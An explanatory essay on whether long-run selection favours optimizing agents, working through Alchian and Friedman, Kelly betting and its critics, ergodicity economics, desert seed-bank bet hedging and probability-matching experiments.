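# Does long-run selection favour optimizing agents, and why do many short-horizon optimizers fail?

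## What it means to say that optimizers win

Economists, biologists and writers on rationality have long argued that agents who pursue their goals well will outlast agents who do not. The argument combines optimization and selection. An *optimizer* compares its options and takes the one that scores highest on some objective, like a shopper who checks the price of the same kettle in every shop and buys the cheapest. *Selection* is a process in which some types grow or persist and others shrink or vanish because of how they behave. If half the lorry drivers in a country drive recklessly and lose their licences at ten times the rate of the rest, most of the remaining drivers will soon be careful ones, even if nobody has learned to drive better.

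The claim that selection favours optimizers can mean three things. The first is *as-if maximization*, in which survivors behave as if they maximized something, although nothing in them calculates. In the standard example, from Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), plants grow to the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, not because the plants want light. The second, stronger meaning is that survivors really do maximize, so that some person or mechanism inside the surviving firm or animal compares the options. The third is that agents who look far ahead end up dominant, which is more a claim about time than about calculation. A market full of low-cost producers is decent evidence for as-if maximization, but it isn't evidence that any manager calculated anything, let alone planned far ahead.

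### Telling whether an agent has a goal

*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that an observer predicts best by assuming that the agent seeks some outcome and adapts its actions to reach it. An example is a cat that finds the kitchen door shut and goes round through the garden to its bowl. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a number. Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese, equally likely to be on its left or its right, and moves left or right. An observer who assumes nothing gives each direction a probability of one half. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes can usually do better. The score is the resulting gain in predictive accuracy, measured as the average logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what the mouse did. For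 a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, accuracy rises from −0.69 to −0.50, which gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

The score depends on behaviour alone, so a clockwork mouse that made the same movements would get the same number. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, concluding that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that any score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. The paper also finds difficulties in attempts to infer goals from a system's internal states. If that is right, behaviour can support little beyond the as-if version of the claim. The version in which survivors really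 maximize needs evidence about how they reach their decisions, and that evidence is itself open to dispute.

### What selection needs

Selection operates only under certain conditions. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) revisits three proposed by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Outside biology, the second condition becomes retention, meaning that behaviour which did well in one period must still be around in the next. In Alchian's analogy for business, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

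Selection stops if any one of these conditions is missing. If all firms are identical, there is nothing to select. If traders pick a new strategy at random every morning, the winner is richer the next day but the winning strategy is gone. If every type grows at the same rate, their shares don't change.

Selection depends on differences in growth per unit of time. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism in which every individual splits into two. Type A splits after one day and type B after two. Both types produce the same number of offspring per parent, but A doubles every day while B grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. After ten days, a single A has become 1,024 and a single B has become 32. *Fitness*, or expected reproductive success, must therefore be measured over a stated period to predict anything.

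Selection can also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, which introduces a 2017 journal issue on business strategy, describes Carroll and Harrison's models of competing organizations. Competition in those models took a very long time to settle, and in many cases stronger strategies never displaced weaker ones that had become established early. The firms that lead an industry at a given time may therefore owe their position more to early entry than to better strategy.

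### Alchian's argument and Friedman's

The economist Alchian objected to the textbook model in which a firm surveys its costs and demand and picks the action with the highest profit. He argued that under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible profits rather than a single one, and the ranges of different actions overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit than another but also a wider range, neither can be called the maximum, so the instruction to maximize profit doesn't determine which one a manager should choose.

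In Alchian's alternative, firms that realize positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to those results. He illustrated this with an example in which nobody reasons at all. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where traffic will continue, even though no traveller foresaw anything. Alchian made the same argument about wages. Even if every employer told a survey that higher wages had not changed how many people the firm employs, firms that happened to use less labour per unit of capital would have lower costs and better odds of surviving, so the industry's average use of labour per unit of capital would still fall.

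This result is weaker than it may seem, because survivors have beaten only the competitors they actually faced. Alchian compared the process to a race, in which the award goes to the "relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

He also gave luck a large role. In a thought experiment borrowed from the French mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. A hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years, with heirs taking over. A firm's age is therefore poor evidence of foresight unless one knows how many firms started and what risks they ran. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, summarized in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, luck carries over from one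 period to the next and is sometimes extreme. Under those conditions, very good results increasingly reflect luck, and selection can even work against the most skilled firms.

Milton Friedman drew a much stronger conclusion in 1953. He wrote that the "apparent immediate determinant of business behavior" could be "anything at all", including habit or random chance. He argued that a business prospers and gains resources to expand when it behaves as a rational and informed maximizer of returns would, and that otherwise it loses resources and can last only with resources from outside. He concluded that economists may assume firms maximize returns, because the assumption summarizes the conditions for survival. Like Alchian's firms, Friedman's need not calculate, so this is still as-if maximization, but the process now leads to the optimum rather than just the best behavior available.

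Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, observe that selection can work only on behaviour already present in the economy, so if no firm maximizes profits, no profit-maximizing firm can win. The economist Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that have come close to the optimum, by luck or by skill, will earn enough to survive. But some firm must first come close, and Alchian doubted that trial and error would get it there. He wrote that a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but may have to go down for a while to reach the top of the mound. Trial and error is even less reliable in a changing environment, because a firm cannot compare today's result with what some other action would have brought. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*,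 recalls that when he put Friedman's argument into simple formal models in the 1960s, the conclusion depended on assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned.

### The case for long views

An agent's *horizon* is how far ahead it looks when weighing the consequences of a choice. A farmer who holds back grain for spring sowing has a horizon that reaches at least to the next harvest. Horizons rarely end sharply. Economists mostly describe the gradual fading with a *discount factor*, a number below one by which an agent multiplies the value of a benefit for each period of delay. More patient agents have higher discount factors. With a yearly factor of 0.9, $100 promised in ten years counts for about $35 today, while with a factor of 0.99 it counts for about $90.

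The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to keep selecting for patience and planning until units that can take longer views dominate. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he describes history as a contest among organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future, though almost all the behaviour it has produced is short-term. Predators plan over part of a chase. Farmers learned to plan over a year, but only after much cultural selection. Modern organizations manage modest plans over a few years but do badly at longer or larger ones. Another of his essays, *Long Views Are Competitive*, illustrates the advantage of longer views with a firm whose costs are slightly higher than its rivals'. The firm can be fairly sure of lasting another year but is much less likely to last several decades, because a small disadvantage takes time to drive it out of business.

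Hanson suggests that selection has not yet produced long views partly because long-range planning is hard and partly because planners are not held accountable for it. The failure of a five-year plan may end a planner's career, but a fifty-year plan can fail after a comfortable career is over. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the prediction. Selection favours long views only if long plans work better than short ones, and by Hanson's own account, long plans that do so have been scarce so far.

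In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson also predicts that as-if maximization will become explicit with enough further evolution. People have evolved a mix of habits and desires that, in their ancestors' environments, roughly amounted to wanting many descendants. He expects their descendants to know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants. His reason is that habits suit the environments that shaped them, while an explicit goal helps an agent work out what to do when its environment varies. If he is right, explicit maximizers should do better than as-if maximizers when conditions change, but have little advantage when conditions are stable.

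The AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. "What natural selection selects for is patience," he writes in *Why might the future be good?* An agent that cares about the far future has reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever it eventually wants to do with them. A person who hopes to fill the universe with happy people and a person who hopes to fill it with copies of himself will therefore act much alike for a long time. Selection will favour both over people who care only about next year, but it will not favour either set of values over the other. Patient investors accumulate wealth, people who care about later generations may have more children, and people who care about government a century from now will use their political influence for that rather than for victories today.

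Christiano sees two reasons why history looks different. Animals, including humans, seldom decide what to do now by reasoning backwards from a distant outcome. Values also do not copy well. A foundation meant to last for generations must hire new staff, who slowly pull its aims back towards those of the general population. Where this failure of retention is severe, patience cannot accumulate, however large its benefits.

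Another objection, from a reader of the essay, was that agents with stable, far-sighted goals might be too inefficient to survive against cruder competitors. Christiano thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future is weak in the long run and could win only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. That exception is large, since many contests end early and irreversibly. It is also unclear whether biological selection always favours patience. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev modelled parents who divide resources between their offspring and their own survival, and found that the young may well be "too impatient" and the old "too patient". The claim that selection favours patience has firmer support for financial markets, at least in theory. Blume and Easley report that in models with a complete set of assets, discount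 factors help determine which traders survive.

### When the average misleads

Looking ahead matters because the choice with the best average result is not always the one that leaves an agent best off over time. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use a coin toss to show how much the two can differ. A fair coin turns $1 into $1.50 on heads and $0.60 on tails. The *arithmetic mean*, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, is $1.05, so the bet looks good.

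If the player stakes the whole sum again, the two tosses have four equally likely results: $2.25, $0.90, $0.90 and $0.36. The mean has risen to about $1.10, but three players in four have lost money. After a hundred tosses the mean is about $131, while a player who has thrown fifty heads and fifty tails has roughly half a cent. A few enormous fortunes keep the mean up. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) analyses the same gamble and concludes that a single player's wealth approaches zero with probability one. The typical player's wealth follows the long-run growth rate, which is the average logarithm of the growth factor per toss and is negative here.

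A player who maximizes expected wealth after the next toss will accept this bet every time. Such a player is an optimizer by any reasonable definition and makes no mistake in the arithmetic. The trouble lies in the objective, and it makes the player a *short-horizon optimizer*, one whose objective leaves out later consequences that decide whether it survives. The usual end is *ruin*, a state from which there is no return: a gambler who has lost the last dollar cannot place the next bet. (The coin player never quite reaches zero on paper, but any minimum stake would finish the job.)

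An objective can also go wrong by measuring the wrong thing. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that an agent pursues in place of the outcome that matters. For example, a school might drill its pupils in old exam papers to raise the pass rate, and they learn little else. A proxy can mislead even an agent with a very long horizon.

### Four questions for every case

Gamblers, plants, firms and traders have little in common, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

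1. What did the agent maximize, or what did its behaviour look as if it maximized?
2. Over what horizon?
3. What did selection reward?
4. Who survived?

Selection may reward something quite different from what the agent maximized, so the third question must be answered separately, from how types actually grow or disappear. In the gamble above, the player maximized expected wealth over one toss, but repeated play rewarded compound growth over many tosses. The player who took every favourable bet would almost certainly end up poorer than a rival who declined to play and kept the dollar. Answering the fourth question requires a list of everyone who took part, including those who failed, as Borel's coin-tossers show.

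## Repeated bets on a favourable coin

Peters and Gell-Mann's player could only bet everything or not bet. Suppose instead that a player can choose how much to bet on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The bet pays even money, so a $10 bet on heads wins or loses $10. She starts with $100, bets on heads as often as she likes, and carries her gains and losses forward. How much should she bet each time?

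A player who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything on each toss. Staking a fraction f of her money multiplies it by 1 + f with probability 0.6 and by 1 − f with probability 0.4, so the arithmetic mean of the factor is 1 + 0.2f, which is highest, at 1.2, when f = 1. After ten tosses at that stake, mean wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.19, times the starting sum. But about 99.4% of players have nothing by then, because a single tails loses everything. The rest, a fraction of 0.6¹⁰ or about 0.6%, toss ten heads in a row and hold 1,024 times what they started with.

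Hsieh and Barmish (2017) point out in *On Kelly Betting* that a player who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything on an even-money bet, however slightly the odds favour her. She would do so even on a coin that landed heads 50.1% of the time.

### The long-run growth rate

After n tosses with W wins and L losses, the player's starting sum has grown by a factor of (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L. The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, W ln(1 + f) + L ln(1 − f). As the tosses accumulate, the share of wins settles at 0.6 and the share of losses at 0.4, by the law of large numbers. The long-run growth rate, or average logarithm per toss, is therefore

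g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This rate is largest at the stake where its slope, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero. That gives 0.6(1 − f) = 0.4(1 + f), so f = 0.2. For an even-money bet won with probability p, the same steps give f = 2p − 1, which gamblers call the Kelly rule. At a stake of 20%, g is about 0.020, so a typical fortune grows by about 2% per toss and doubles roughly every 34 tosses.

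The table compares several stakes. Half of all players end up at or above the median and half at or below it.

| Stake on each toss | Long-run growth rate | Mean wealth after 100 tosses (start = 1) | Median wealth after 100 tosses (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 0.015 | 339 | 4.4 |
| 40% | −0.002 | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 50% | −0.034 | 13,781 | 0.03 |
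| 100% | minus infinity | 83 million | 0 |

Mean wealth keeps rising with the stake, while median wealth peaks at a stake of 20% and then falls. The growth rate reaches zero at a stake of about 39%. Above that, wealth shrinks towards zero with probability one, even though every bet is favourable. This coin produces three wins in five bets on average, and at a stake of 50%, three wins and two losses turn $1 into 1.5³ × 0.5², or about 84 cents.

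### What Kelly and Breiman proved

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, arrived at the rule through a question about communication. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), he imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games between equally matched teams over a private wire before anyone else knows them. Noise makes some of the messages wrong. If 60% are right and the gambler can still bet at even money, he is in the same position as the player with the coin. Kelly showed that the fastest growth rate the gambler can achieve equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had defined it. Here that rate is about 0.029 bits per game, or 0.020 in natural logarithms.

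Kelly also compared two gamblers who never stop playing. He wrote that the gambler who stakes the growth-maximizing fraction will, with probability one, "eventually get ahead and stay ahead of" one who stakes any other fraction. He added that he had shown this only against rivals who do not vary their fraction over time or in response to past results.

Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, removed that restriction. He assumed that the player repeats the same game independently, that the game has finitely many outcomes, and that money is infinitely divisible. Under those assumptions he compared a Kelly player, who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth at every toss, with a rival using any strategy at all. His main results were these:

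- **Time to reach a target.** As the target grows, the Kelly player's expected number of tosses to reach it becomes smaller than that of any rival with an essentially different strategy. For smaller targets a rival may be quicker, but only by a limited number of tosses. (This result needs a technical condition, which the 0.6 coin meets.)
- **Relative wealth.** With probability one, the rival's wealth divided by the Kelly player's settles at a finite value. The expected value of that limit is at most one.
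- **Unlimited lead.** Suppose that the rival never risks losing everything at once. If her shortfalls in expected logarithmic growth add up to infinity, the Kelly player eventually becomes richer than her by any multiple one cares to name.

A rival who always stakes 30% has an expected log growth about 0.005 lower per toss, and these shortfalls add up without limit. If she instead stakes 30% on the first toss only and 20% from then on, she has a 0.6 probability of winning that toss and remaining 8% richer than the Kelly player for ever, and a 0.4 probability of losing it and remaining 12.5% poorer. The expected ratio of her wealth to the Kelly player's is exactly one, as Breiman's result allows. A Kelly player is therefore sure to beat only those who keep departing from the rule by enough.

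It can also take many tosses before a Kelly player is very likely to be ahead. The probability that a Kelly player is richer than someone who always stakes 10% is about 70% after 100 tosses and about 94% after 1,000. Breiman found that a player who wants the best chance of reaching a given sum within a fixed number of tosses should use a different strategy, although the Kelly rule does almost as well when the number of tosses is large.

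### Sixty-one players with $25 each

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, let people play this game for real money. Their 61 players were mostly college-age students of economics and finance and young professionals at finance firms. Each got $25 and 30 minutes, enough time for about 300 flips, to bet on a simulated coin. The organizers told them in bold text that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any amount in their account on either side. The organizers paid out the final balance up to $250, a cap they revealed only when a player placed a bet that could reach it.

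Of the 61 players, 28% went bust, meaning they finished with less than $2. Only 21% finished at or near the cap, with at least $200. A third ended with less than their original $25. The average payout was $91, and Elm Wealth's *Lessons from Betting on a Biased Coin* (2016) reports a total of $5,574. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, someone who staked a constant 10%, 15% or 20% of their money on heads had a 95% chance of reaching the cap.

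The players' average stake was 15%, which is below the Kelly stake and sensible in a game with a cap, but they varied their bets wildly. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip, some of them on tails. Quite a few thought they should raise their bets after losing. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once, and those who did so most often tended to do it after a run of heads. Only five players had heard of the Kelly rule, and two of those five barely doubled their money or broke even.

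This is poor evidence about expected-wealth maximizers, because few of the players seem to have maximized anything consistently. It does show how easily people with some financial training can ruin themselves in a game that favours them. The stakes were also small enough that losing $25 would not ruin somebody with a salary and savings, who might reasonably take more risk with it than with a whole fortune. The cap and the time limit matter too. In the simulations, a constant stake of 40%, which loses money in the long run, still reached the $250 cap about 70% of the time, because its large swings often took a player to the cap before the long-run losses set in.

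*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents trained by trial and error to maximize their expected return in a repeated coin game where gains and losses compound. The agents, trained with a standard method called PPO, lost less than a policy of always betting the maximum, but they still finished with less than they started with.

### Samuelson's objection

This does not determine how a person ought to bet. An *expected-utility maximizer* assigns a number, called utility, to each level of wealth and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For the Kelly player, utility is the logarithm of wealth, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much to her as going from $1 million to $2 million.

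The best stake depends on how a person feels about risk. If utility is the square root of wealth, the best stake on the 0.6 coin is about 38%. That is just below the stake at which growth stops, and a typical fortune would take around 660 tosses to double. If utility is minus one divided by wealth, which makes heavy losses very painful, the best stake is about 10%. Neither bettor should switch to 20% just because many tosses remain.

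The economist Paul Samuelson rejected the Kelly rule as general advice for this reason. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he accepted that a growth-maximizing bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer in a long sequence, but denied that this made the strategy optimal. He showed that for people whose utility is a power of wealth, such as the square root, the Kelly rule is the wrong choice over any number of bets and never becomes a good approximation to the right one. He had argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that judging a gamble requires considering the utility of each outcome as well as the probability of a gain.

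The coin lands heads 50 times or fewer in just under 3% of 100-toss runs. With exactly 50 heads, the Kelly player loses 87% of her money, while a player who stakes 10% on each toss loses about 40%. Someone who dreads the larger loss can reasonably give up some growth to avoid it.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly betting but agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. In a simulation he describes, players began with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. Over 1,000 runs, Kelly players had a median final wealth of $17,269 and a worst result of $18. Players who staked half the Kelly amount had a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145, and 95% of them finished ahead, compared with 87% of the Kelly players. Many investors would prefer the half stakes, and that preference is consistent with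 Kelly's and Breiman's mathematics.

### Ergodicity economics and its critics

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators reject the framework in which Samuelson made his objection. Their approach is called *ergodicity economics*. They call a quantity ergodic if its average over all possible cases equals its average over time in a single case. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because if everyone stakes everything, mean wealth grows by 20% per toss while each player goes broke. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, so its average predicts what happens to one player over time.

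Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, argue that an expected value is an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen, and is often irrelevant to the person deciding. They propose that people maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time. The right utility function then depends on how wealth grows. It is logarithmic when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and linear when they are fixed amounts that add up. On this view, much of what economists call a taste for risk reflects people's circumstances.

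An expected-utility maximizer whose utility function does not match the way wealth grows can still gain utility over time, although Peters and Adamou write that she is guaranteed to lose it. For example, the wealth and utility of the cautious player who stakes 10% both rise in the long run with probability one, though her wealth grows more slowly than the Kelly player's. Peters and Adamou's warning does apply to a player whose utility function leads her to stake more than 39%. An earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, similarly objected that the freedom to choose any utility function can serve to "justify reckless behaviour".

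Critics doubt that the approach adds much to Kelly. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe it as traditional growth maximization "with a new metaphysical justification". Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories using an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. Growth maximization prescribes a single share for the risky asset. Expected-utility theory divides that share by a number measuring the investor's aversion to risk, so the two agree only when that number is one (logarithmic utility). Toda then considers an investor who also earns a salary and must decide how much to spend when young, in middle age and in retirement. He argues that economic theory can handle this problem, but a rule for maximizing the growth of wealth gives no answer. This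 seems the more serious objection, because people generally want money in order to spend it.

Toda's charge of pseudoscience is harder to sustain. He concedes that growth maximization makes a testable prediction in the two-asset case, and an experiment has tested another prediction. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), participants behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses were proportional to wealth, and closer to linear utility when they were fixed amounts. If that result holds up, ergodicity economics has found something about how people choose, though this wouldn't show that they should choose that way.

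### Who gets rich and who is rational

Samuelson and Peters largely agree about which bettor ends up with the most money, and their quarrel is mostly about which bettor is rational. Samuelson (1979), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, wrote that a person who maximizes the average logarithm of wealth will, over enough bets, almost certainly "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". He did not regard being beaten as a sign of error. Peters and Adamou expect growth maximizers to accumulate more resources than everyone else and come to dominate their environment. Only the question about money matters for a claim about selection. Selection on wealth favours the Kelly player over the player who stakes 10%, even if both are rational.

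The answer about money also depends on how many people play and whether they share. If a million players each toss their own coin and stake everything every time, after 27 tosses about one of them will have any money left, 134 million times the original stake. A million Kelly players together would have only about 2.9 million times one player's original stake, so the reckless group is far richer. After 40 tosses, the chance that any reckless player remains is about one in 750. If the reckless players instead pooled their money and divided it equally after every toss, their total would grow by nearly 20% per toss, much faster than the Kelly players' total. Sharing would not help if they all bet on the same coin, because the first tail would bankrupt everyone. Robson, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, draw the same distinction between risks that strike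 individuals separately and risks that strike everyone together.

The Kelly player is just as much an optimizer as the player who stakes everything, because she picks the stake with the highest expected logarithm of wealth. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, make the general point that a growth maximizer can be treated as an expected-utility maximizer with a particular utility function. The coin example is therefore evidence against maximizing expected wealth when a player's own winnings compound, but not against optimizing in general.

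Planning further ahead would not help the player who stakes everything. Staking a fraction f of her wealth multiplies her expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f on each toss, whatever happened before, so she would still stake everything on every toss if she maximized expected wealth after a hundred tosses. The Kelly player needs to look only one toss ahead, because maximizing the expected logarithm of her wealth after the next toss also maximizes long-run growth.

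That objective suits situations where gains are reinvested at odds that do not depend on how much anyone bets, which is seldom true of financial markets. Offspring compound much as winnings do, and according to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, biologists have largely based their models of how lineages cope with uncertain environments on Kelly's gambling model. Kelly gave an example where his rule fails. A gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar every week on the bet with the highest expected return. On the 0.6 coin he would gain an average of 20 cents a week, while a gambler who staked only 20 cents would gain an average of 4 cents. With probability one, the gambler who stakes the whole dollar would eventually be ahead.

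## Desert plants whose seeds wait

An annual plant sprouts, sets seed and dies within one growing season. In a desert, a drought can kill all of a year's seedlings before any of them sets seed. Many desert annuals persist through such years because only some of their seeds germinate each season, even in good seasons. The rest stay alive in the soil and form what ecologists call a seed bank.

Dormancy has a cost, because some of the waiting seeds die before they ever sprout. In good years it would be pure waste if seeds could recognize a good year in advance, but desert weather gives them little to go on. A long dry spell may follow an early rain, as ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko (2020) point out in *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments*. In a year when no plant reproduces, dormant seeds are the only way for a lineage of annuals to survive. (A *lineage* is all the descendants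 that carry the same inherited rule of behaviour, such as germinating half the seeds each year.)

### The best share to germinate

Suppose good years and droughts are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a drought. A seed that stays dormant survives to the next year with probability 0.8, whatever the weather. If a share g of a lineage's seeds germinates every year, a good year multiplies the lineage's seed count by 10g + 0.8(1 − g) and a drought multiplies it by 0.8(1 − g).

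The arithmetic mean of the two factors is 0.8 + 4.2g, which is highest, at 5, when every seed germinates. But if every seed germinates, the first drought wipes out the lineage, so its chance of lasting ten years is 1 in 1,024. Over many years, a lineage's growth depends on the geometric mean of the factors, which biologists call geometric-mean fitness. This is the long-run growth rate from the coin game, expressed as a yearly factor. Here it is highest when about 46% of the seeds germinate (g = 4.2/9.2).

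| Share germinating | Factor in a good year | Factor in a drought | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 46% | 5.03 | 0.43 | 2.73 | 1.47 |
| 75% | 7.70 | 0.20 | 3.95 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 9.08 | 0.08 | 4.58 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

A lineage that germinates 46% of its seeds typically grows by 47% a year. One that germinates 90% shrinks, even though its average yearly growth factor is much higher. Biologists call the cautious strategy *bet hedging*, which ten Brink and colleagues define as reducing the variance of fitness even though this lowers its arithmetic mean. Bet hedging is "diversified" when offspring differ, as dormant and germinating seeds do, and "conservative" when all take the safer course, for example by sprouting late in the season.

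The biologist Dan Cohen introduced this way of reasoning about seed banks in 1966. If good years have probability p, each germinated seed yields Y seeds in a good year, and dormant seeds survive at rate s, the best share of seeds to germinate each year is (pY − s)/(Y − s). With the same yield and survival as before, this share rises to 78% if eight years in ten are good and falls to 18% if only one in four is. Even at 18%, the lineage in the second case shrinks by about 9% a year, because dormancy protects against unpredictable bad years but cannot make up for too few good ones.

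### Germination in the Sonoran Desert

Some of the best field evidence that dormancy is a hedge comes from Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona. If it is a hedge, species whose reproduction varies more from year to year should germinate a smaller share of their seeds. The ecologist Lawrence Venable found this pattern in 22 years of records on ten species of desert annuals. According to the Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks*, variation in rainfall drives the variation in reproduction, and the species whose reproduction varies most are more sensitive to rain.

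That result is in the right direction, but it doesn't show whether the plants germinate about as many seeds as they should. Jennifer Gremer and Venable went further with a model of the seed bank based on 30 years of data. The model includes crowding, so each seedling leaves fewer seeds when more come up together. Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, added each species' response to rainfall. For ten species, they calculated the evolutionarily stable share of seeds germinating, at which no rare variant with a different share could spread.

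The model's predictions explained 69% of the variance in germination among the species, but the plants usually kept even more seed dormant than predicted. The survival of dormant seeds had the largest effect. It ranged from 27% a year in *Monoptilon belliodes* to 83% in *Evax multicaulis*, and species whose dormant seeds survived better germinated fewer of them. Species that reproduced better in dry years germinated more of their seeds.

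Another winter annual, *Clarkia xantiana*, fits the theory much less well. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022), in *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*, combined 15 years of monitoring with three years of field experiments on 20 populations. Delayed germination raised long-term fitness in only seven populations. The best share of seeds to germinate was two to five times the observed share, and the share was no lower in populations facing greater risks.

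Their model left out crowding, which may account for part of the gap. In simulations by ten Brink and colleagues, dormancy evolved even when every season was good, as long as early seedlings took resources or space from later ones. The Sonoran data therefore support bet hedging fairly well as an explanation for differences among those ten species, but not for seed dormancy in general.

Hedging may also offer these plants only limited protection against future changes in rainfall. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) summarizes a later study of ten Sonoran species, all of which became less abundant under predicted rainfall. Lower average rainfall harmed them more than less reliable rainfall did. Letting the plants switch immediately to the best germination strategy helped only a little.

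### When everyone faces the same weather

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, apply the same logic to behaviour in general. Individuals in their model do not learn or calculate. Each chooses once in its life between actions *a* and *b*, picking *a* with a probability f that its offspring inherit. The choice determines how many offspring it leaves.

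Brennan and Lo give the example of an animal that nests either in a valley or on a plateau. The weather is sunny with probability 0.75 and otherwise rainy. In sunny weather, a valley nest produces three offspring and a plateau nest none. Rain floods the valley and reverses the outcomes. An individual has the best chance of leaving offspring if it always nests in the valley. In their simulation, a lineage that did so grew from 10 members to almost 16 million over 13 sunny generations in a row, which had about a 2% chance of happening. It died out when it rained in generation 14. A lineage that chose the valley 75% of the time had only about 31,000 members at generation 13, but it reached 174 million by generation 25.

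Choosing each option as often as it turns out to be right is called *probability matching*. In this example it gives the fastest long-run growth, at about 1.71 per generation. Exact matching is a special case. More generally, a mixture of *a* and *b* grows fastest if two averages are both above one. The first is the offspring from *a* divided by the offspring from *b*, averaged over the weather. The second is the same average with *b* divided by *a*. Otherwise a lineage does best by always choosing the same action.

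This assumes that every member of the lineage faces the same weather. If the weather at each nest were independent, about three-quarters of the valley nests would succeed every generation, and a large lineage that always chose the valley would grow by a steady factor of 2.25. The best choice for the individual would then also be best for the lineage. Real risks usually fall between these two cases. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*, a study of development in a nematode worm, notes that the random events affecting members of a population are correlated but not identical.

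### An experiment with 82 volunteers

People match probabilities too, even when it costs them money. When a coin lands heads 70% of the time, most people guess heads about 70% of the time, which makes them right on 58% of tosses. Always guessing heads would make them right on 70%. Brennan and Lo suggest that this habit evolved where everyone shared the same risks, and that people now apply it where risks aren't shared.

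Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, tested the idea on 82 volunteers at MIT. Each guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear next. One picture appeared 70% of the time, but participants had to discover this. Some participants earned two virtual dollars for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If these payoffs were numbers of offspring in a shared environment, selection in the model would favour mixing guesses. Others earned two for a correct guess and one for a wrong one, and with those payoffs selection would favour always guessing the more common picture. Under both schemes, anyone who only wanted to earn the most should have guessed the more common picture every time.

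The researchers excluded seven participants who seemed inattentive and everyone's first 50 guesses. Among the remaining 75 people, those with the two-or-nothing payoffs mixed their guesses more, as the model predicted (p = 0.022 in a one-sided test). This is a little surprising on ordinary economic grounds, since they had twice as much to lose from a wrong guess. The median participant was right 129 times in 200, while always guessing the more common picture would have averaged 140. People who had taken classes in probability and statistics mixed more than the others, perhaps because they were trying to beat the game.

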